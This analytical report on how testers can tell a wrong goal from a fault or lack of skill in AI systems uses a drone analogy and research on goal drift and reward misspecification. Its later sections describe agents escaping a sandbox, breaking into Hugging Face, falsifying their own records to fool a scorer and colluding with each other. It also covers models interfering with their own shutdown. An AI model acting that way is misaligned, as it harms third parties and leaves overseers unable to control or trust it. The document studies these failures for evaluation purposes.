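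A marble in a bowl also meets both conditions. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push, but nobody thinks it has a goal. To exclude the marble, Nagel added that the variables controlling the process must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau replies with a steel pendulum hung above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull it back to rest, and neither depends on the other, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Nagel's later version requires the system's own structure to bring about the correction. An example is the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, which has no effect once someone disconnects it. Bedau answers that a marble also stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

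Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work. He also notes that if persistence were sufficient for goal-directedness, a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal, because it would be persistent with respect to the wrong state. He means this as an objection to the theory, but testers face the same problem, since persistence alone would not let them tell a malfunction from a wrong goal.

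### Why faults persist too

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, but its thermometer reads three degrees low. The room settles at 23°C. It returns to 23°C after someone opens and closes a window, and it reaches 23°C whether the house starts cold or warm. A faulty thermometer can therefore produce a coherent, persistent error.

A boat with a jammed rudder also keeps circling after a gust, but around a different point. Changing the starting point therefore helps to identify this kind of fault. If the drone steers by compass alone and its compass is off by a fixed angle, moving the takeoff point 100 metres east also moves the finish 100 metres east. A drone that aims for the road's end still finishes there.

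Turning the thermostat's dial reveals its fault, but changing the room's starting temperature does not, because the thermostat does steer towards a fixed temperature. If someone turns the dial up by two degrees, the room settles at 25°C, still three degrees too warm. The room temperature rises with the setting and the error stays the same, which suggests that the device has the right goal and a faulty measurement. The marble, by contrast, still rolls to the bottom wherever someone sticks a paper target on the side of the bowl.

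Testers can do the equivalent with the drone by moving the vehicle. If a crooked camera makes the drone hover ten metres north of the vehicle, it will hover ten metres north of the new position too. A drone that aims for the road's end will not react to the move.

### Moving the end without making it harder to reach

Moving the goal may make it harder to reach, in which case a miss could reflect a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues controlled for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a small grid world and asked it to walk to a marked goal square by the shortest route, one step at a time.

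The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six levels of wall density, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

The model did worse as the task became harder. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Its choices also became less consistent. If the researchers had moved the goal without regard to difficulty, they could not have told whether the model's mistakes came from confusion about the goal or from the difficulty of the maze.

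They therefore altered each grid in four ways that preserve its size, wall density and the length of the shortest route. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of behaviour. For the share of runs that reached the goal and the share of correct moves, the smallest p-value was 0.179, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the effects were small.

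A good test for the drone would be to swap the start and the goal, so that it takes off from the road's end and the vehicle is parked at the old takeoff point. The distance and obstacles would be the same, so a drone that managed the original flight should be able to manage this one. A drone that had learned to seek the road's end might hover where it started.

In the grid world, though, the goal square always carried the letter G, and no other feature had become a proxy for it. The model followed the letter wherever it moved, which is evidence that it robustly pursued the right goal. The result doesn't show how a system with a wrong goal would behave in the same trial.

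### The useless key

Another set of grids came closer to testing for a wrong aim. In the first version, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

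The 75% is less striking than it sounds because only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal, and a wrong move chosen at random would often go towards the key as well. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. Alternatively, the model may have overlooked the missing door and been following the prompt, which stressed that it must pick up the key before it can open the door.

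In a third layout, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The two layouts without a door test for preferences of different strengths. When both routes are equally long, the model can take the one with the key without any extra steps, so even a faint preference can appear. When the key lies off the route, the model has to take extra steps to reach it. Testers who suspect a candidate goal could place the decoy further and further from the intended goal and record when the system stops going for it. A preference that disappears as soon as it requires extra steps is much less worrying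 than one that survives a long detour.

### A wrong map or a wrong aim

Nagel held that people attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program that controls it, and *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* endorses his view. Researchers can at least try to examine such a program in a neural network. Arghal and colleagues trained probes (small separate networks) on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, to predict what each square of the grid contained. The better type of probe was right for about 70% of squares, and on average it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position.

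The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, and that the model was still trying to reach the goal. In this report's example, the same distinction would separate a drone that flies to the end of the road because it mistakenly locates the vehicle there from one that flies there wherever it locates the vehicle.

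The evidence that the model steers by the decoded map is incomplete. If it did, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, but the map predicted them slightly worse: 82.5% of moves were correct on the decoded map, against about 87% on the real grid. The decoded maps did better only when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, which also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. The researchers also copied activations from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. Copying them into one layer of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying them into every layer always did. The probes can therefore read information about the goal, but nobody has shown where the model uses it.

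After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. A tester who probed only after this reasoning might wrongly conclude that the system had lost track of the goal.

### Changing what the end is worth

Animal psychologists have a test for a similar problem. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food or out of habit, and steady pressing doesn't show which. In the early 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and colleagues separated the two with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made the food unattractive by following it with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food.

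Experimenters must withhold the food in the last stage, or the rats could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. With no food, a rat will press less only if it combines what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, so their pressing was goal-directed. After much longer training, rats tended to keep pressing, which is the sign of a habit.

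Persistence can therefore be evidence for a goal in one test and against a supposed goal in another. If a drone returns to its course after a push, it may well be pursuing a goal. But if it keeps flying to a place after the supposed reason for going there has disappeared, it probably wasn't going there for that reason.

For the drone, the equivalent disturbance has to make the vehicle worthless without telling the drone where to fly. Suppose the drone has learned, in separate exercises over open fields, that a certain radio code means another drone has already found the vehicle and a visit will earn nothing. The testers send the code when the drone is halfway down the road. A drone that is looking for the vehicle should break off its search, even if its camera is colour-blind and it could never have found the vehicle. If the drone carries on to the end of the road, it was not flying there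 to find the vehicle. An ordinary "return to base" command would not work as a test, because a drone can learn to obey it whatever its goal.

A drone that ignores the code could still have either a wrong goal or a habit of following roads. To find out which, testers could penalise the drone for hovering at the end of a test strip, without any flight along a road, and then return it to the original road with learning switched off. If it no longer flies to the end, reaching the end was its goal, but if it still does, it probably has a habit. Many trained controllers convert camera images directly into steering and cannot combine what they learned about the end with what they learned about the road, so the test will often indicate a habit.

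Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a competent habit can still be a goal failure, because the behaviour only has to be consistent with some other goal. Engineers would need to retrain the drone in either case, but testers' ability to predict its behaviour would differ, because a habit depends more on familiar cues.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers can change the value of a goal more easily for a language model, because they can do it in words. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. Unlike the drone, the agent starts with the right goal.

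The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The researchers instructed them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They split the stocks into a profitable, polluting group and a clean, less profitable group, so that each purchase served one goal at the expense of the other. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024.

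In the first experiment, the agents traded for 30 simulated quarters under pressure towards the competing goal. They received news about the fund's troubles or its rivals' success, emails from dissatisfied staff and stakeholders, and distracting technical questions. Once an agent strayed, it also received news stories praising the new direction. No message directly told it to change its goal. The researchers scored drift through action as

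drift = share of budget invested for the assigned goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

and counted any negative result as zero. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

When the prompt only stated the goal, every agent drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. A prompt that told them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. Since the clearer instruction mostly solved the problem, some of the drift may have come from a loose reading of the original prompt. A fund manager told to "maximise profits" might reasonably think that pensioners' complaints matter too.

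The second experiment is closer to outcome devaluation. The agents with the emissions goal first had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a means to an end. Once the fund reached a certain size, profit no longer served that end, and the agents had to notice this and return to cutting emissions. Even the emphatic prompt did not prevent drift in this experiment. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell many of those it already held. The researchers scored this separately as drift through inaction, which was generally larger than drift through action.

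Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with one word repeated to the same length produced much less drift, so the length of the record was not the main reason. Clearing the record of past trades while leaving the portfolio unchanged removed the upward trend. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

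Given this explanation, an agent that keeps buying clean stocks under pressure in the first experiment may be holding to its goal or repeating its earlier answers. Only changing the goal distinguishes the two, just as devaluing the reward distinguishes a rat's goal-directed behaviour from habit.

### Newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters when they had an explicit prompt and were tested under pressure alone. On its own, this result would have suggested that goal drift was a solved problem.

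The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly for 30 quarters. Several carried on in the wrong direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the earlier agent had also been through a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered completely every time. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old holdings. Most models recovered much better when the task was instead to order a queue of emergency patients.

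In the most revealing test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited its original instructions to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Models in this test almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly, so the runs that stayed with profit pursued the wrong goal coherently and competently. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models in those runs had overlooked the edit or had disregarded it because of the earlier context. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, which suggests that some of the failures came from not noticing the edit.

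Disturbances can also be more informative when tested in opposing pairs. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and planted comments in the code that argued for the opposite. They then swapped the two values. When GPT-5 mini had to favour speed and the comments argued for security, it broke the rule in none of the runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth of 12 tasks. In the reverse case it rarely broke the rule. A merely distractible agent should drift about equally in both directions, so a large difference suggests that the agent tends towards one particular goal.

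Some agents also broke rules without pressure. A second check, which looked for violations the agent had explicitly planned, did not confirm these cases. Saebo and colleagues think they may have been capability failures.

Current military test and evaluation lacks a criterion for goal drift, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). Setting one is difficult partly because an agent should change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, and to an observer this can look like drift.

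### Which disturbances separate the explanations

Four drones could all miss a vehicle parked halfway along the road, each for a different reason. The first has a crooked camera and hovers ten metres north of the vehicle. The second is colour-blind and searches until it reaches the end of the road. The third has a habit of flying 600 metres, the length of the training road, and stopping. The fourth aims for the end of the road.

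| Change | Crooked camera | Colour-blind camera | 600-metre habit | Aims for road's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, or a push off course | Usual spot | Road's end | Road's end | Road's end |
| Takeoff point 100 m further back | Usual spot | Road's end | 100 m short of the end | Road's end |
| Vehicle moved to a new spot | 10 m north of the new spot | Road's end | Road's end | Road's end |
| Road extended by 200 m | Usual spot | New end | Old end | New end |
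| Code meaning "vehicle already found" | Breaks off | Breaks off | Carries on | Carries on |

Disturbing a drone with wind or pushes does not help distinguish between any of the explanations, because each drone ends up where it would have without the disturbance. These trials measure robustness, which is useful to know for other reasons, but a drone that passes all of them may still be reliably reaching the wrong place. Putting pressure on a language model also does not distinguish between the explanations when nothing about its goal changes.

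Moving the takeoff point identifies the drone with the habit, and moving the vehicle identifies the one with the crooked camera. Only the drone that aims for the end of the road both flies to the new end and ignores the code. Testers need both results, because the colour-blind drone also flies to the new end and the drone with the habit also ignores the code. They should also check that the drone responds to the code over an open field, since a drone with a broken radio would also fail to respond.

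Real systems will be less clear-cut than these four, and extending the road helps only if the testers already suspect that its end matters. Suppose every road in the simulator ended at a warning sign, and the drone had learned to seek the sign. If the testers extended the road but left the sign where it was, the drone would stop at the old end and ignore the code, and the testers would record a wrong goal as a habit.

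## Finding another way when the route is blocked

A system adapts if it switches to different means to the same end when its usual means fail. A net stretched across the road tests for this. Wind and pushes don't, because the drone can correct for them by doing more of what it was already doing. The marble in the bowl is persistent but doesn't adapt, because if someone glues a small wall across its path, it comes to rest against the wall. A thermostat doesn't adapt either, because it keeps calling for heat after its boiler has broken.

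Adaptation is therefore better evidence of a goal than persistence is. If a drone backs away from a net, flies round a row of houses and rejoins the road on the other side, its route is hard to explain without mentioning its destination. Still, a system can get past an obstacle without adapting to it.

### Repetition, luck and built-in rules

Suppose testers hang a net across the road and the drone still reaches the road's end. It may have flown at the net repeatedly until a corner came loose. This is blind retrying, because the drone kept using the same method until the net gave way. To rule it out, testers need a net that holds and a log of every attempt. If they record only the drone's arrival, blind retrying would look like a successful detour.

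A drone that explores at random will also drift past the net sometimes. As a control, testers can fly the drone through the same scene without the net. If it wanders just as much on the open road, the net did not cause the detour. Similarly, fetching a key is weaker evidence that a model is adapting to a locked door if the model also fetches keys where there is no door.

Testers can also calculate how much luck would explain. Suppose the net has five openings, only one of them is wide enough, and the testers move that one before each flight. A drone that picks at random tries the right opening first on 20% of flights. The probability that it does so on at least nine flights out of ten is about four in a million:

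10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

The comparison is fair only if the drone can see which opening is wide. If it can't, even a drone with a firm goal has to explore, but it should stop exploring once it has found a way through.

The third possibility is that an engineer programmed a fallback rule, such as "if blocked, climb to 40 metres and continue". A drone following this rule flies over the net in an orderly way, and climbs only when the net is there, so it passes the first two controls. Testers therefore need an obstacle that was absent from training and that the rule cannot handle. For example, they might block the air above the road as well, leaving a side street as the only way past.

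The test should control for learned reflexes in the same way. If the training flights included power lines, the drone may have learned to steer round whatever is in front of it and then resume its heading. A drone that only had a habit of flying 600 metres could also do that. A better obstacle is a dead end that forces the drone to fly away from its destination first, because a reflex that always resumes the old heading would keep bringing it back into the dead end.

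Testers can rarely be sure that an obstacle is new to a language model, because its training text covers so much. A failure to adapt is also weak evidence, since a drone that is bad at finding detours will stop at a net whatever its goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident is useful here because the agents met a series of obstacles, and outside researchers could read what the agents wrote while dealing with each one.

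*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the researchers worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes to itself before it acts), and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The researchers' statements about what agents believed or wanted depend largely on the chains of thought.

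The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. About 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

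### What the agents already had

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigators' report, said the agents wanted to steal the test solutions.

But the agents did not need stolen solutions by then. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, this took them less than four hours, and the attack began more than two days later. The reasoning here is similar to outcome devaluation. If the agents' only goal had been to get answers, they should have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once they had an easier source.

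They carried on because they expected the answers to fail. After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that an automatic scorer would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. From then on, they worked mostly on making a false success look genuine. Wijk and colleagues infer that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

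OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have scored full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so hundreds of agents spent days getting round an obstacle that did not exist. In the control without the net, a drone that wrongly detects a net will likewise detour on an open road, and its flight will look like random exploration unless the testers know what it detected.

The evidence about the agents' motives is mixed. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. According to the labels, the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have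 time to check these labels in detail. They add that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something interesting.

### How the approach changed

The table gives the main obstacles in general terms, with what the agents tried next.

| Obstacle | What agents tried instead | Result by 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| The specified flaw could not yield the flag | Asked other agents for help and worked out how flags are generated | A correct flag for any task |
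| A scorer that they thought would reject such flags | Easier versions of the target programs, interference with the grading, falsified records | Progress on all three, but no general way past the scorer |
| An agent stops running when it submits, so it cannot watch the scorer | Left scripts behind that reported to the other agents after submission | The beginning of the command that starts the scorer |
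| A restricted dataset on Hugging Face | Other people's exposed credentials, requests for access, then a break-in | Private data, but nothing that helped with the scorer |

Each new approach dealt with the specific reason the last one had failed, which blind retrying does not explain. The scripts are the clearest example. No agent could learn anything from its own submission, so agents that were nearly out of time submitted on behalf of the others.

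The agents misdirected some of their effort. Some deleted logs after concluding that the scorer probably did not use them. Others predicted the timing of computer resets from very little data and were wrong. An agent can adapt even with poor judgment, as long as it changes its methods in a way that depends on its goal.

### Applying the controls

Nobody ran the same tasks with the obstacle removed, but the mixture of possible and impossible tasks is a rough substitute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were related to the hardest 22%. If the 93% is a share of the discussion, the agents discussed an average hard task about 47 times as much as an average easier one. Agents that were exploring for its own sake would have spread their attention more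 evenly.

The comparison has a weakness, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find other routes. To separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty, a tester could give agents with easy tasks as long to run as agents with impossible ones, and see whether they also looked for ways round the rules.

The incident meets the control for novelty less well. According to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), agents in training worked out in May how to communicate through OpenAI's systems and get help with difficult tasks. Asking other agents for help was therefore not new in July, and training may have reinforced it. The break-in is more likely to have been new, but the investigators did not examine the training.

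The 700 agents are also weaker evidence than they appear, because most of them did not find the detour for themselves. They read about it in messages from other agents, and some were carrying out assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. A researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they joined in so readily. For a tester, 700 agents that follow a few leaders count as a handful of independent observations. The same would apply to a drone swarm in which one drone finds a gap in the net and the rest follow.

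### The agents that held back

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. The investigators describe one agent that declined after concluding that what it had found was malicious. A few others objected only to particular actions. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the plan.

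These were exceptions. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part in the attack. Some had stopped running before it began, and others kept to their own tasks. A tester who counted every non-participant as a refusal would greatly overestimate how many agents objected.

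The refusals, and what many participants wrote, also show that the agents could recognise the limits of their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This matters for the capability condition, but whether that condition holds also depends on how testers word the intended goal. If the goal was to retrieve the flag through the specified flaw, no agent could have achieved it on an impossible task, and under Shah and colleagues' definition such a failure would not count as goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI presumably wanted the agents to solve the task within the rules or else stop, and the agents could have stopped. Testers should therefore decide in advance what the system ought to do when it cannot succeed.

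### Falsified records and other limits

The agents also tried to change the records of their own actions, and at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' set showed a clear interest in doing so. Agents had deliberately inserted false results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier record, though they could have missed subtler falsification. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They rarely wrote about deceiving people, but some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face.

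Wijk and colleagues say they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the transcripts were so long. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no instance of the model misleading them, but could not rule it out. They think the data cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel between 7 and 13 July.

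OpenAI set the scope of the investigation jointly with the investigators and could redact confidential details. The investigators could not experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### What the case proves

The incident is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was goal-directed. Over hundreds of runs, they tried a long series of different methods, nearly all of which make sense only as ways to beat a scorer. A broken component could not explain this, and a lack of skill is an even worse explanation.

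The agents' exact goal is harder to identify. "Pass my own test" fits many of them. One had planned to leave a reporting script behind when it submitted, but deleted the script because it might spoil the agent's own score. "Help the group beat the scorer" better fits others, which volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs so that the other agents would learn something, sometimes after reasoning that they had already lost their own chance of passing. Testers who considered only the first goal would have recorded these volunteers as incoherent.

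On either description, the agents' goal came from the test that OpenAI had assigned. Without a scorer, they would have had nothing to fool. The detour therefore fits the pattern of specification gaming and does not show that the agents brought a settled purpose of their own to the test. Forlini likewise describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking.

The same conduct could have had different causes. NASCUS reports that some of the training tasks in May were impossible to solve without hacking or other misbehaviour. If agents earned rewards on such tasks, training may have taught them that a blocked route is a reason to break the rules. Alternatively, the pressure of an impossible task and the example of hundreds of other agents may have been enough to cause the conduct in July. OpenAI would need to change its training in the first case, while in the second it might do more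 good by removing broken tasks and keeping agents apart.

More transcripts of the attack would not settle the matter. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal for investigating such incidents includes the ability to rerun the models in similar situations and to search the training data for earlier examples. METR also suggests retraining with parts of the data removed, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

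### When a model avoids being switched off

An unclear instruction can lead to the same kind of detour, as a dispute from 2025 shows. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems. This is adaptation by the definition above, and a reader could easily conclude that the models wanted to survive.

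Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the behaviour and found that the models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions made clear that accepting it took priority. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it in every model.

Both groups nonetheless attribute the behaviour largely to a tendency to finish the task, and Palisade had not claimed that the models had a drive to survive. The user had asked the models to solve the problems and also to accept being switched off, but had not said clearly enough which mattered more. A model that worked round the shutdown was pursuing a goal its user had set.

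A tester who sees a suspicious detour should therefore reword the instruction and rerun the same scene before concluding that the system has a wrong goal. If the detour disappears, a misread instruction is the likelier explanation. Critics of the re-analysis point out that a clear order might not correct a misunderstanding. The model's planning might already take into account that staying switched on helps it finish, and the order might simply outweigh that. In that case the detour could return in a situation the order does not cover. Testers can check by trying several wordings and several obstacles, including some that the clarified instruction does not mention.

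Misreading is a weaker explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions were clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. But the instructions also included a warning that other approaches would fail, which an agent could take as a fact about the scoring to work around. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. The obvious next test was to add an explicit ban on touching outside systems, but the investigators could not run it because the main model had been deactivated.

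### Correctly aimed systems make detours too

A drone that really is looking for the vehicle will also fly round the net. Developers want this, since a system that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats persistence as valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment. It says the agents rarely gave up even when their tasks appeared impossible (quoted in Reece, 2026). This persistence would have earned praise if the agents had found an unexpected but permitted solution.

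Adaptation on its own is therefore evidence that a system has a goal, but not evidence of whether that goal is right or wrong. A test has to record where the system ends up as well as the detour it takes. If the net hangs between the takeoff point and the vehicle, a drone that correctly aims for the vehicle and one that wrongly aims for the end of the road will both fly around it, and only their finishing points will differ.

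Testers can learn more from the same net by hanging it beyond the vehicle. A drone that finds the vehicle stops before it reaches the net. One that passes the vehicle and then works its way round the net has overcome an obstacle to reach a place where nobody sent it. It might still be a colour-blind drone continuing its search, so the testers should repeat the flight with the "vehicle already found" code. They should also record where each flight finished, because if they score only whether the drone got past the net, one that flew straight over the vehicle will get full marks.

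## Errors that grow as the system becomes more capable

Testers can also learn from how a patrol drone's misses change as the company improves it. Misses caused by poor flying should become rarer with each version, while those caused by a wrong goal may become more frequent.

### The argument, premise by premise

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate the reasoning with a system that plans using two learned parts. A transition model predicts which state will follow from an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward that state will bring. The system uses the first to predict the results of several plans and the second to choose among them. The argument then has five premises:

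1. The system's behaviour depends both on how well it predicts outcomes and on how it evaluates them.
2. Improvement makes the predictions better and leaves the evaluation unchanged.
3. If the evaluation is right, better predictions bring the system closer to the intended goal, so its errors shrink.
4. If the evaluation is systematically wrong, better predictions bring it closer to the wrong goal.
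5. By the intended standard, reaching the wrong goal is worse than fumbling.

Ngo and colleagues use the first four and leave the fifth implicit. They say only that a better transition model "could" worsen a goal failure, and the fifth premise shows why the caution is necessary. Let c be the probability that a drone reaches the place it aims for, F its average error when it fumbles, and W its error when it reaches the wrong place. Then

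error with the right goal = (1 − c) × F

error with the wrong goal = c × W + (1 − c) × F

As c rises, the first error falls at rate F and the second changes at rate W − F. In the earlier example with four lay-bys, a drone that picks one at random has an error of 1.5 (F), and one that always flies to the wrong lay-by has an error of 2 (W). If c improves from 0.5 to 0.9, the error falls from 0.75 to 0.15 for a drone with the right goal and rises from 1.75 to 1.95 for one with the wrong goal. The rise is a third as steep as the fall, so testers need more flights to detect it. If the wrong place is close to the right one, W may be smaller than F, and the drone's error will then fall even though its goal is wrong.

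The second premise can also be false. The research on planning agents suggested that evaluating a target takes skill, so a more capable system may evaluate its targets better too.

The marker is the sign of the slope of error against an independent measure of capability:

slope = change in error ÷ change in capability

A positive slope of error against capability favours a goal failure, and a negative one favours missing skill. A flat slope fits either a constant fault or a wrong goal that the system already reaches every time. Testers have to measure capability independently of error. If they measured it by the share of vehicles found, error would fall by definition as capability rose. Armed forces already plot failures over a system's development in reliability growth curves, so they would be familiar with the idea of a slope.

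### Code that copies bugs

OpenAI tested Codex, a language model it had trained on public computer code, for something like a wrong goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) informally calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it, and incompetent if it lacks the ability.

The formal definition has two conditions. First, the model must be capable of the output the user would prefer. Engineers can show this by tuning the model or by finding another task it can do that requires the same skill. Second, the model must be able to tell when the user wants that output and when the user wants a different one. This condition excludes systems that had no means of telling what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues' later definition has a version of the first condition but not the second.

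Codex wrote worse solutions to programming problems when the example code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, than when the examples were correct. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code reduced it only a little.

A growing gap between a model's scores after good and buggy examples is weaker evidence than a growing error rate. In an invented example, a small model solves 10% of problems after good examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30% and 20%. The gap widens from 2 points to 10, but the large model makes fewer errors in both conditions. The gap still has an advantage for diagnosis, because the model's score after good examples shows what it can do.

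The paper discusses the objection that buggy examples might confuse the model, which would make the result a capability failure. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because the training data contained plenty of code with similar bugs. They assumed without testing that Codex could easily learn to recognise an instruction to write correct code, so the second condition is less well supported than the first.

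A more serious difficulty is that Codex learned to continue text as its training data would. In that data, buggy code tends to follow buggy code, and a larger model imitates this pattern more faithfully. This can still count as a goal failure, but imitation alone can explain the growing gap. The first remedy the researchers suggest is removing buggy code from the training data.

### Agents that improve at the wrong task

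Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the slope more directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these, they trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, called proxies, and evaluated them on the true reward. Depending on the environment, their largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest.

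In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road so that cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

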